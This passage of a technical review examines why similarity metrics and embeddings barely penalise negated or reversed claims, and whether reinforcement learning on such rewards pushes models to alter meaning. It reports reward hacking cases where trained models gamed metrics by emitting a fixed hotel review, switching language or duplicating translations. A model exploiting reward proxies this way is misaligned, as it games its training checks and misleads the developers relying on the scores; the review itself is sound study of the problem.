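Negated copies score high with embeddings as well, and this has several causes.

One reason is that encoders learn a word's meaning from the words that appear around it, an approach based on the distributional hypothesis in linguistics. This works well for "drug" and "medicine", which occur in similar sentences, but opposites do too. For example, both "safe" and "unsafe" fit between "the drug is" and "for children". Truong and colleagues attribute encoders' insensitivity to negation and opposites to this kind of learning.

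*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) describes a 2020 experiment by Allyson Ettinger. She had BERT, a language model on which BERTScore and BLEURT build, complete sentences such as "A robin is a …" and "A robin is not a …". BERT gave the subject's true category in both versions, which made the negated sentences false.

Another cause is dilution. Suppose, as a simplification, that an encoder gives every word a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and adds these vectors up. The cosine between a text of n different words and the same text with one word added is then

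$$\cos=\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+1}}$$

which is 0.949 for nine words and 0.998 for 200, almost the same as ROUGE-L. Real encoders adjust each word's vector to its context, so "not" can also shift the vectors of "safe" and "drug". How far the cosine falls depends on how large training has made those shifts.

BERTScore compares individual tokens, but averaging their scores also dilutes the effect of one added word. Each of the nine words in the reference matches its own copy in the negated output, so recall stays close to 1. Only "not" has no counterpart. If its best match had a cosine of 0.8 and the other words matched perfectly, precision would be 0.98 and the F1 score 0.99.

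The ratings developers use to judge encoders also contribute. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the scale of a standard benchmark for textual similarity, converted to run from 0 to 1. A pair of sentences on different topics gets 0, a pair that shares only a topic gets 0.2, a pair that is roughly equivalent but differs in some important information gets 0.6, and a completely equivalent pair gets 1. The scale has no rating for contradiction. By its standard, a cosine of 0.7 for "safe" and "not safe" isn't clearly wrong, since the two sentences share everything except one important piece of information. The score becomes a problem when a developer uses it to measure whether a text kept its meaning.

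### Negation in the vectors but not in the score

A high cosine between a sentence and its negation might mean that the encoder has lost the "not", or that the "not" changes the vector in a way that hardly affects the cosine. Some evidence supports the second explanation.

Cao used groups of three texts: a sentence T, its paraphrase P and its negation N. The cosine of two embeddings is a sum with one term for each dimension of the vectors. Let $u_k(T,P)$ be the term for dimension k when comparing T with P. Then

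$$v_k=u_k(T,P)-u_k(T,N)$$

measures how much dimension k helps to place the paraphrase closer to the sentence than the negation. Cao averages this over many such groups, divides by the largest average, and gives each dimension the weight

$$w_k=\frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_j e^{a\bar v_j}}$$

where a larger a puts more emphasis on the dimensions that respond to negation. This method leaves the encoder itself unchanged, yet it significantly improved how well the similarity score separated negations from paraphrases. Reweighting can't create information that the vectors lack, so the ordinary cosine must have been drowning it out with information about the topic.

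Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, examined the same problem in CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space. For queries such as "a dog", CLIP scored a photograph containing the object higher than one without it in 88% of comparisons. For queries such as "no dog", the photograph without the object is the correct match, but it scored higher in only 11% of comparisons. CLIP ranked the photographs in nearly the same order for a query and its negation, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

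The text vectors still contained a usable signal of negation. When Alshehri and colleagues subtracted the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X", the differences pointed in similar directions for different objects, with a cosine of 0.62. Ranking photographs by this direction alone gave the right order in 70% of comparisons. They also split each query's vector into a part explained by the named object and a remainder, then amplified the remainder. This raised accuracy on simple negation from 12% to 66%, but it couldn't help with "neither A nor B", because the remainder for those queries pointed towards images that contained the objects.

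These experiments compare texts with images, so their figures don't carry over to rewards that compare texts with texts. But together with Cao's results, they make it likely that the similarity score causes much of the problem. If so, a developer may be able to recover some of the lost distinction without a new encoder.

### How far learned metrics fall

Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) built *DEMETR*, a large set of minimal pairs for testing translation metrics. They took 1,000 sentences in ten languages, translated them into English with Google Translate, and corrected or replaced poor translations. They then introduced one error at a time, using 35 kinds of change to produce about 31,000 examples. A change might add "didn't" to a verb, turn "pain" into "pleasure", or replace 1979 with 1997. They scored the original and altered translations with 14 metrics, most of which used a human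 reference.

For errors classed as critical, BERTScore gave the altered translation a lower score in 98% of cases, BLEURT-20 in 99% and COMET in 96%. BLEU did so in 80%, and ROUGE-2, which counts matching two-word sequences, in 77%. The overlap metrics probably failed so often because ties counted as failures. If the translation already used a different word from the reference, replacing that word with its opposite doesn't change the number of matches, just as "not safe" scores the same as "very safe" when the reference contains neither "not" nor "very".

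A learned metric therefore nearly always reacts to a critical error, but it may not react much. To measure the size of the reaction, Karpinska and colleagues compared the drop in score with the drop that an empty output causes. With S for the score, r for the reference, t for the translation, t′ for its altered version and ∅ for the empty output, the sensitivity is

$$z=\frac{S(r,t)-S(r,t')}{S(r,t)-S(r,\varnothing)}$$

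A sensitivity of 0.15 means that the error lowers the score 15% as much as writing nothing would. Anschütz and colleagues list the values for BLEURT-20 and add their own measurements for MPNet, a widely used sentence encoder, using cosine similarity as the score.

| Change to the translation | BLEURT-20 | MPNet cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Claim negated | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Word replaced with its opposite | 0.09 | 0.07 |
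| Number replaced | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Name replaced | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Pronoun's gender changed | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Last word repeated four times | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Unrelated translation | 0.81 | 0.98 |

BLEURT-20 penalised a reversed claim slightly less than a repeated word that any reader would recognise as a slip. The repeated word barely changed MPNet's score, so the two metrics have different weaknesses. Changing numbers affected both scores less than any other edit that altered what a sentence asserts.

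BERTScore shows the same pattern. It was the most sensitive of the original metrics to negation, at 0.21, but its sensitivity to a wrong number was only 0.044. Its sensitivity to lowercasing the whole sentence, a harmless change, was 0.33, more than seven times its sensitivity to the wrong number. Karpinska and colleagues note that Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) also found COMET insensitive to errors in numbers and names.

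Scoring without a reference translation doesn't necessarily help. COMET-QE, a version of COMET that compares the translation only with the source text, did poorly on changed numbers and pronouns. It also did no better than chance at telling a correct translation from an unrelated one. PRISM-QE, which also uses only the source, was right for 97% of the critical errors, so the problem is specific to COMET-QE and not caused by the lack of a reference.

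These results show that learned metrics can detect some changes of meaning. If two answers in a GRPO group differ only by a "not", BLEURT-20 will nearly always rank the faithful one higher, and GRPO will reinforce it. But answers to the same prompt usually differ in many places. In an example from Anschütz and colleagues, BLEURT-20 gave 0.67 to a sentence that both paraphrased and negated its reference, which suggests that reversing a claim lowers the score little enough for better phrasing elsewhere to make up for it.

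The examples in *DEMETR* are single sentences based on references of 15 to 25 words, mostly from news and informational texts. *DEMETR* doesn't measure sensitivity in page-long reports, where a single change should lower the score even less because it makes up a smaller share of the text.

### Tests of embedding models

In 2025, Truong and colleagues used MPNet to compare the sentence "Global warming is real" with three others. The flat denial, "Global warming is a hoax", came closest, with a cosine similarity of 0.81. The affirmation "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored 0.78, and "There is not enough evidence to claim that global warming is real" scored 0.72.

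In one larger test, an encoder receives two queries that differ in a negation and two documents, each of which answers one of the queries. It passes only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time, but MPNet passed only 8% of the time. An encoder can do worse than chance because, if it largely ignores the negation, it ranks the same document first for both queries and fails.

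Another test used altered versions of statements from the biomedical literature. Cosine similarity to the original should have been highest for a change in certainty such as "might", lower for "there is no evidence that", and lowest for a negation. MPNet's cosines had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with that order. This result is particularly relevant to medical reports because it covers weakened claims as well as reversed ones.

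In 2025, Cao tested eight models newer than MPNet, from the GTE, BGE, E5 and mxbai families. They are general-purpose encoders that had done well on a broad benchmark of embedding tasks. Cao took sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair, and checked whether the original sentence was closer to its negation or to its partner.

When people rated a pair's similarity below 0.2, the negated copy was closer to the original than the partner sentence was in 99% of cases. This is not a fault in itself, because a negated copy at least shares the original's topic. For ratings between 0.6 and 0.8, the negated copy was closer in 52% of cases. Even when people rated the pair between 0.8 and 1, meaning nearly or fully equivalent, the partner was closer in only 77%. A reward based on the cosine would therefore fail to rank the faithful paraphrase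 above the negated copy in almost a quarter of those cases.

People rated the similarity of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96. Cao tried nine encoders on this pair. Eight scored the first sentence as more similar to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both comparisons a cosine of 0.95.

In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues at Oracle (2026) used SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder, to compare a 44-word sentence with edited versions of it. The original said that funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing the phrase to "may not be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.98, higher than the 0.96 for "may very well be available". This is a single sentence, and the harmless edit added two words while the negation added one. Also, "may not be available" does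 not strictly contradict "may be available", though an applicant would read the two quite differently.

Kersting and colleagues also ran a larger experiment that bears on dilution, in which a language model rewrote the second of two consecutive sentences from US federal regulations, either faithfully or with a clearly different meaning. They tried to detect the changed meanings, allowing each method to withhold judgement on half of the cases. Cosine distance missed 25% of the changed meanings it judged when SONAR embedded both sentences as one vector. A method that used SONAR to embed each sentence separately, and compared the step from one vector to the next, missed 7%. The two methods didn't judge the same cases, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that unchanged text makes a change next to it harder to detect.

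### The same words in a different order

Negation adds a word, but reordering the words already in a sentence can also reverse its meaning. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same six words, so a score that only counts single words treats them as identical. ROUGE-L, which accounts for word order, gives the pair 0.67. Yet it gives only 0.55 to "flights to Florida from NYC" when compared with the first phrase, even though the two mean the same thing.

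The flights example comes from *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He's (2019) collection of 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap. They made pairs with different meanings by swapping words of the same type within a sentence, such as two places or two adjectives, and using a language model to keep only natural results. They made pairs with the same meaning by translating sentences into German and back. Five people judged whether the two sentences in a pair meant the same thing.

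Researchers built the PAWS collection because existing training data contained few pairs of sentences with similar wording but different meanings. In a large set of question pairs from Quora, only about 1,000 pairs used exactly the same words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. A network trained on such data can do well by treating high word overlap as a sign that two sentences mean the same thing. BERT learned to do this. After training on the Quora pairs, it classified over 90% of other pairs of that kind correctly, but only 33% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training raised its accuracy on the PAWS pairs to 85% without reducing its accuracy on the original data. A simpler model that ignored word order couldn't learn the difference even with those examples.

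The BERTScore paper tests its metric and several older ones on both kinds of Quora pair, without any training on the task. Each result is how often a metric scores a random paraphrase above a random non-paraphrase, so 0.5 is chance.

| Score | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

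BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR fell almost to chance. BERTScore kept most of its accuracy, probably because its vectors depend on context, so the vector for "Florida" is somewhat different after "from" than after "to". But it still ranked the wrong pair higher nearly a third of the time.

The jump from 33% to 85% shows that a neural network can learn to tell near-copies apart if its training data contains them. Developers have since used negated examples to retrain metrics and encoders, with some success.

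### Stress tests and a search for weak points

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged human-written texts by increasing amounts and checked whether a metric's average score kept falling. In the negation test, they negated a growing share of the sentences.

Negation isn't among the blind spots they found. This agrees with the accuracy figures in *DEMETR*, since a metric passes the test if negation lowers its average score at all. The same metric can still penalise negation too weakly to guide training.

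Many metrics failed when He and colleagues tested them by cutting off the end of a text. On news summaries, the failures included ROUGE-L and the F1 version of BERTScore. BERTScore's recall fell as the summary got shorter, but its precision rose and offset the loss. He and colleagues suggest that different summaries of an article tend to resemble each other more at the beginning than at the end, so cutting the end removes mostly words that wouldn't have matched. If the last sentence of a summary limits its main claim, a model could therefore drop that sentence with little or no loss of score. In tests on single translated sentences, where the text and the reference were nearly identical, every metric detected the truncation.

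He et al. also wrote a program that searched for edits that would damage a translation but barely lower its BERTScore. At each step, it tried deleting each token or replacing it with one of 16 alternatives, and kept the edit that left BERTScore highest. The edited translations scored much lower on several other metrics but only slightly lower on BERTScore. One edit changed "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" and raised BERTScore by 0.28%. Another changed "he" to "they" and raised it by 0.17%.

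When the researchers turned these findings into general rules, such as always swapping pronouns, the rules didn't fool BERTScore across the whole dataset, because its weak points varied from sentence to sentence. This limits what the search implies for training. A search program can pick a different edit for each sentence, but reinforcement learning mostly strengthens habits that earn reward across many prompts, so weak points that appear only in scattered sentences are harder for it to exploit.

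## When a model gains by changing the meaning

A score that barely reacts to a "not" permits a reversal of meaning, but a model needs some reason to write one. The argument that training pushes models towards such changes has four premises:

1. The reward has blind spots, meaning kinds of change in meaning that barely move the score.
2. The policy can produce texts with those changes.
3. Something that training favours is easier to get by making the change.
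4. Nothing else penalises the change.

Experiments with negated copies, swapped words and altered numbers have shown that blind spots exist. The model can also produce texts that exploit them, since it gives every possible text some probability. But training acts only on answers the model writes. If it reverses a claim in one answer in a thousand, about 6% of groups of 64 answers contain a reversal, and the other groups can't reinforce or discourage one. Most of the disagreement is over whether the model gains anything by changing the meaning.

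### The reference itself scores highest

The main objection is that a reference-based score is highest for the reference itself. A perfect copy of "the new drug is safe for children under five" has a ROUGE-L score of 1, and adding "not" lowers it to 0.947. The reversed sentence still scores high, but a model that can write it could score higher by leaving out "not".

This is correct for a model that can already reproduce the reference. But a model usually starts with answers that differ from the reference in many ways, and GRPO only compares the answers in a group with each other. Suppose it writes these four:

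| Answer | ROUGE-L | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| the new drug is **not** safe for children under five | 0.947 | +0.70 |
| the new drug is **possibly** safe for children under five | 0.947 | +0.70 |
| this drug is safe for children under five | 0.824 | +0.30 |
| children younger than five can take this medicine without harm | 0.211 | −1.71 |

Training raises the probability of the reversed claim more than that of the faithful sentence in the third row, and it makes the faithful paraphrase much less probable. Replacing the paraphrase with the negated copy gains 0.74, while then deleting the "not" gains only 0.05. Matching the wording therefore gains 14 times as much as getting the claim right, so a policy unsure of the facts will learn the reference's phrasing long before it learns when to write "not".

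The ratio depends on the metric. BLEU gives the third answer 0.742 and the negated copy 0.658, so the faithful answer ranks first, but the negated copy still gets a positive advantage of +0.48. In this short sentence, BLEU rewards wording about twice as much as polarity (whether the claim is affirmed or denied), and the ratio is far higher in a long text.

The objection becomes stronger again later in training. Suppose the model has learned the wording and writes three exact copies and one negated copy. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.947, and the negated copy's advantage is −1.73. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a gap of 0.05 now matters as much as a gap of 0.74 did before. If the prompt contains the information needed to get the claim right, training on ROUGE-L will then teach the model to use it.

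In long answers, the wording may never settle that far. In one example, 200-word answers have ROUGE-L scores that typically vary by about 0.056, and a wrong "not" lowers the score by about 0.001. If half the answers contain the wrong "not" and the rest of the wording varies independently, it takes roughly 50,000 answers, or about 800 groups of 64, for the difference between the two halves' average scores to reach twice its standard error. A large training run can easily produce that many, but a run with six answers to each of 1,000 prompts produces only 6,000 per pass.

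### When the model can't know the facts

Sometimes the input doesn't settle what the reference says. Suppose a blurred X-ray leaves a 20% chance that there is fluid in the patient's lungs. In cases like this, the radiologist's reference is "there is no fluid in the lungs" four times out of five and "there is fluid in the lungs" otherwise. Either sentence scores 0.923 against the other, so the model's expected scores are

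$$\text{“no fluid”: } 0.8\times 1+0.2\times 0.923=0.985,\qquad \text{“fluid”: } 0.2\times 1+0.8\times 0.923=0.938$$

Training therefore favours "no fluid", which contradicts the reference in one case out of five. The reward favours the more likely sentence, as a plain accuracy score would, without any second objective.

A missed finding and a false alarm lower the ROUGE-L score equally. But if missing the fluid does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the expected harm is 2 units for reporting "no fluid" (0.2 × 10) and 0.8 for reporting "fluid". A policy that switches from the cautious "fluid" to the likelier "no fluid" therefore raises its ROUGE-L score but serves patients worse.

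### A theorem on when one reward can rise while another falls

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined how common such conflicts are. Let J₁(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns from the training score, called the proxy, and J₂(π) its average under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains a π and a π′ with

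$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and a reward is trivial if every policy earns the same amount.

Their theorem concerns decision problems with finitely many situations and actions, in which a policy can reach every situation and rewards depend only on the current situation and action. The set of policies must also contain an open set, roughly a policy together with every sufficiently small change to its probabilities. Under these conditions, two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable must be equivalent, meaning that they rank policies the same way. So if a non-trivial proxy ranks policies differently from the true reward, some change of policy will raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

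The reason is easiest to see with one prompt and a finite list of possible texts. A policy is then a list of probabilities, and its average reward is a weighted sum of the texts' rewards. Write each reward as a vector with one number per text, shifted so that the numbers add up to zero, and call the vectors R₁ and R₂. Now change the probabilities slightly in the direction

$$v=\frac{R_1}{\lVert R_1\rVert}-\frac{R_2}{\lVert R_2\rVert}$$

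If θ is the angle between the two vectors, J₁ changes in proportion to ‖R₁‖(1 − cos θ) and J₂ changes in proportion to −‖R₂‖(1 − cos θ). The proxy (J₁) therefore rises and the true reward (J₂) falls unless the vectors point in exactly the same direction.

ROUGE-L is hackable because it scores the negated copy higher than the faithful paraphrase. The theorem implies that a better score would be hackable too, unless it ranked every policy as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues also prove that considering only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't rule out hacking.

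Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally important, and it either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards cleaning two of the rooms is safe, but one that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. As a rule, a proxy can leave out details if together they matter less than any single detail it includes. ROUGE-L fails this rule for a medical claim because it gives almost no weight to polarity (whether the claim is affirmed or negated), which matters more than all the wording.

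Proxies like the two-room one exist because the robot has only eight fixed cleaning plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. They require only that at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition. If each policy is represented as a point that records how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on a single line.

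It is unclear how far the main theorem applies to language models. Text generation with a length limit fits its setting, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. But a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it can't adjust all its probabilities independently. The policies it can represent therefore don't contain an open set, which the theorem requires. For infinite policy sets that contain no open set, Skalse and colleagues give one example with an unhackable proxy and one without.

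The theorem also doesn't predict what training will do. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and they concede that their definition may be too strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if they conflict only because the proxy gives some brilliant behaviour a low reward. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy might undervalue solving climate change, but this matters little because the robot is unlikely to learn to do that while learning to wash dishes.

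*Correlated Proxies* (2024) suggests a definition of reward hacking that is closer to practice, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as less strict. The proxy must correlate with the true reward for some starting policy, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than that starting policy. By this definition, ROUGE-L isn't hackable when the model can reproduce a correct reference, because the best-scoring policy is then also faithful. ROUGE-L could be hackable in the X-ray case if the model started out cautious.

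### Adding a second objective

The objection from the reference's perfect score weakens further if training also favours something besides the wording. Let S be the surface-form reward, G the second objective, and α the weight on wording, so that the total reward is αS + (1 − α)G. Suppose that reversing a claim lowers S by d and raises G by Δ. The reversal then pays if

$$\Delta>\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,d$$

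For the nine-word drug sentence, d is 0.053, so with equal weights the reversal increases the total reward if it raises G by more than 0.053. A classifier that rewards cautious medical advice could easily score "not safe" higher than "safe" by that much. For an exact copy of a 200-word reference, d is only 0.0025, so even if the wording has 90% of the weight, raising G by 0.023 is enough to increase the total.

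*MO-GRPO* (2025) describes models trained with GRPO to translate into Japanese, with a reward that summed BLEURT, a learned metric of translation quality, and a Japanese readability score. One model, Llama, began to output English text instead of a Japanese translation, which raised the readability score. Any reader would notice this, so it isn't a subtle change of meaning. But it shows that including a learned metric in the reward doesn't necessarily stop a model from raising another score at the translation's expense.

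Some developers use similarity as a threshold instead. In *TextCloak*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GRPO to rewrite exam questions so that people can still answer them but other language models learn little from training on them. The reward penalizes rewrites that are unnatural or whose cosine similarity to the original falls below 0.9. Changes of meaning that keep the similarity above 0.9 aren't penalized for it, so the model gains from them if they raise the rest of the reward even slightly.

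The rewritten questions were still usable. Human annotators and language models rated their usefulness to a person answering them at 2.91 out of 3, compared with 2.99 for the originals. When Zhao and colleagues removed the similarity penalty, the average cosine fell from 0.96 to 0.48. The penalty therefore prevented large departures from the originals, and the model could pursue its second objective without making the questions unusable. It is less certain whether the model made small changes to their meaning, because a question with an altered number can be just as easy to understand and answer.

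### Searches that keep similarity above a threshold

Tests of text classifiers give more direct evidence of what happens when similarity scores stay above a threshold. Researchers take a text that a classifier labels correctly, such as a positive film review, and have a program replace words with supposed synonyms until the label changes, while keeping similarity scores above set thresholds. The result is an adversarial example, a text that fools the classifier, only if the meaning survives. If the program has turned the positive review into a negative one, the new label is correct.

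In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether changes to a text preserved its meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Earlier studies had often asked how similar the original and changed texts were, but people may call texts similar merely because few words differ. Morris and colleagues proposed 4 as the minimum average rating. Changes made by two well-known search programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, averaged 3.28 and 2.70. In one case, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

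They then tightened TextFooler's limits. The cosine similarity had to be at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement and at least 0.98 between the whole sentences, and a grammar checker rejected ungrammatical results. On three collections of reviews, the average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, but the program found a successful change for 5% to 14% of texts, down from 85% to 93%.

Much of the original success therefore probably came from changing the meaning, though stricter limits also exclude some faithful rewordings. The threshold for individual words had the larger effect. Removing it raised the success rate on the reviews to between 53% and 87%, while removing the sentence threshold raised it only to between 23% and 45%. This may be partly because the word vectors came from a method designed to push opposites apart. A high threshold is less useful if the encoder hardly separates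 opposites, and a threshold calibrated for one encoder may be far too low for another.

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, estimated how many successful attacks kept the text's meaning. Five people rated how similar pairs of texts were in meaning, from 1 to 4, and a pair counted as similar if its average was at least 2.5. The attack TextFooler, using the common Universal Sentence Encoder, changed the classifier's verdict on 96.4% of film reviews. When only attacks that kept the meaning counted, the estimated success rate was 41.5%. For Yelp reviews of businesses, the rate fell from 90.5% to 7.2%, so about one in twelve successful attacks kept the meaning.

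Yelp reviews were by far the longest texts in the test. This fits the idea that each change lowers the similarity score less in a long text, so a program can alter more words before the score falls below the threshold. But longer reviews also give people more chances to notice a difference, and each estimate comes from only 100 examples.

Herel and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to how encoders learn. The Universal Sentence Encoder gave "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a cosine similarity of 0.90. Their alternative, which averages the vectors of seven classifiers trained on labelled data, including sentiment labels, gave the same pair 0.63. When they used it as the similarity check, the success rate after human checking rose to 61.4% for film reviews and 36.7% for Yelp, though more than half of the successes on Yelp still changed the meaning.

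The searches did even worse when the target was a translation metric. In *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022) took 440 English translations of German sentences that all the tested metrics had rated highly. Three search programs, including TextFooler, searched for changes that would drop each translation's score into a metric's lowest third without changing its meaning. Three of the researchers checked a sample and judged that only about 9% of the altered translations were still as accurate as before, so in most cases the metric was right to lower its score. Leiter and colleagues point out that changing "Bill is rich" to "Tom is rich" keeps a sentence's sentiment but makes it a wrong translation, so preserving meaning is harder here than in sentiment classification.

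These results support the premise that a second objective can make it advantageous to change a text's meaning. But like the edits that fooled BERTScore, they come from searches tailored to each text, not from training.

### Training a model to make arguments more polite

Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, trained models on such a pair of objectives. The models rewrote abusive, overly emotional or hard-to-follow arguments from online debates and reviews. The reward was a weighted sum of the rewrite's BERTScore against the original argument and a classifier's estimate of how appropriate the rewrite was. They used PPO, the method that preceded GRPO, to train a LLaMA model that already followed instructions.

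The reference here is the model's own input, so the model could always get a perfect BERTScore by copying it. Uncertainty about the reference therefore can't explain any change to the text. Apart from chance effects of training, only the classifier pushes the model to change it.

Ziegenbein and colleagues trained four policies with different weights and had people rate the policies' rewrites of 225 arguments from 1 to 5. Annotators also compared rewrites in pairs, and the researchers used these comparisons to calculate an average rank, with 1 as the best of six.

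| Weight on BERTScore | BERTScore | Meaning preserved (human rating) | Appropriateness (human rating) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.65 | 3.77 | 1.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 2.96 | 3.50 | 2.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 3.38 | 3.15 | 4.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | 4.75 | 2.70 | 5.15 |
| Model before this training | 0.62 | 4.17 | 3.22 | 4.32 |
| Rewrites by people | 0.39 | 3.48 | 3.60 | 3.18 |

Training lowered the model's rating for preserving meaning from 4.17 to 3.38, even though half of the reward was for similarity, measured by BERTScore. Raising the weight on BERTScore from 0.5 to 0.6 brought the rating up to 4.75, but mainly because the model now changed little, and the share of rewrites that the classifier accepted as appropriate fell from 83% to 37%. A developer could therefore easily choose weights that lead the model either to change the meaning or to nearly copy the original.

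A low rating for preserved meaning doesn't always indicate a failure, since rewriting an abusive argument may require new content. People's own rewrites were rated only 3.48. That was slightly higher than the rating for the equally weighted policy's rewrites, but people's rewrites had a lower BERTScore, so BERTScore and human judgement didn't fully agree.

Some annotators also commented on rewrites that reversed or neutralised the original stance. Sometimes the model had changed a single word, such as "not" to "is", and sometimes it had added counterarguments. The argument predicts this kind of change, but Ziegenbein and colleagues found these comments when they examined the policy whose reward had no similarity term. The reversals therefore can't show that a model kept a high BERTScore while changing the meaning. They were also rare, and Ziegenbein and colleagues don't give a count or a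 comparison with the other policies.

The same policy had the best average rank, ahead of rewrites written by people. Readers choosing the better rewrite may care more about tone than about whether it keeps the author's view. A developer who used such choices as a second objective might reward a change of stance instead of catching it.

### How the starting model matters

A change of meaning can also spread without any gain. "Not safe", "possibly safe" and "very safe" get the same ROUGE-L score when the reference is "safe", and one might expect training to leave the balance between them alone. Consider a simple policy with a separate adjustable number for each text, trained by small steps to increase its average reward. If texts a and b both earn r, and the policy's average is r̄, their relative probability changes at the rate

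$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b}=(p_a-p_b)(r-\bar r)$$

When both texts score above average, training increases the more probable one's lead. If the model starts with "not safe" at 30% and "very safe" at 20%, the gap widens even though the reward scores them equally. A language model's texts share parameters, so its behaviour will be messier than this example. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pull towards a single outcome to maximising average reward. It argues that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model only counteracts the pull, and needs careful tuning to do so.

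That penalty can also discourage changes of meaning, so the premise that nothing else penalises them is only partly true. In Ziegenbein and colleagues' version, the model loses β log(π/π₀) for a text, where π is the trained model's probability of writing it, π₀ is the starting model's, and β sets the strength. Suppose β is 0.05 and the starting model writes "not" at a given point in 1% of cases. If training raises this to 99%, the penalty for each "not" is about 0.23, more than four times what ROUGE-L deducts for it in the drug sentence. If the starting model already wrote "not" in 40% of cases, the penalty is only about 0.045. The penalty therefore protects a claim when the starting model gave the alternative a very low probability, but gives little protection when the alternative was already fairly likely. It also makes the starting model's mistakes harder to correct where it gave them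 a high probability.

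## What models learned when trained on text-similarity scores

Researchers have used text-similarity scores to train translation models, general assistants and models that write X-ray reports, with results ranging from total collapse to clear improvement. A failure is evidence that this training pushes models to change meaning only if the meaning changes while the text stays fluent and scores high. Many of the best-known failures are instead breakdowns that anyone would notice after reading a few outputs.

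### Breakdowns that any reader would notice

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained small translation models on six metrics, one at a time. The models first learned to predict human translations word by word. A second stage used minimum risk training, an older relative of GRPO. For each source sentence x, the model proposes 12 candidate translations, and training lowers the expected loss

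$$\mathcal R(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{\hat y}P(\hat y\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat y,y)$$

where the loss Δ is large if the metric gives the candidate ŷ a low score against the reference y. As in GRPO, candidates that score well become more probable.

When Yan and colleagues trained a model to maximise BLEURT in English-to-German translation, BLEURT rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The model gave the same German text, which praises a hotel's location and courteous staff, for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. It gave a version that differs only in one capital letter for another 386, so the two versions make up 36% of its output. BLEURT scored the hotel text 0.87 when the reference was "123", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

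This collapse had two causes. The translation data contained many hotel reviews, so the model could easily produce similar sentences, and BLEURT scored them too highly whatever the reference was. For translation into English, the other metrics stayed steady or rose when Yan and colleagues optimised BLEURT. Optimising BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability another language model assigns it, led a German-to-English model to output "Mallorca!" repeatedly. Restoring the next-word objective alongside the metric, or combining several metrics, made training more robust.

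A translator that answers with a hotel review has abandoned the reference altogether, rather than keeping its wording and reversing its claim. The experiment therefore shows that training can lead a model to produce texts that a learned metric overrates, but not that these texts reverse the reference's claim.

Larger models trained with GRPO have also failed. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve translation into languages with few human translations to learn from. For quality estimation, they used a version of MetricX, a learned metric that scores a translation against its source text without a reference translation. When they trained LLaMAX3, a multilingual model with eight billion parameters, on this score alone, the share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%. MetricX doesn't account for which language the user asked for, so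 a good Korean translation scores well even if the user wanted Chinese.

A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, learned to write every translation twice. MetricX was trained on examples with and without a reference translation, each joined into one string, so the second copy looked like a reference that the first matched perfectly. The larger models didn't do this. Some models also paraphrased the source sentence in its own language instead of translating it. All three failures are easy to see in the output.

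### Added content in translations

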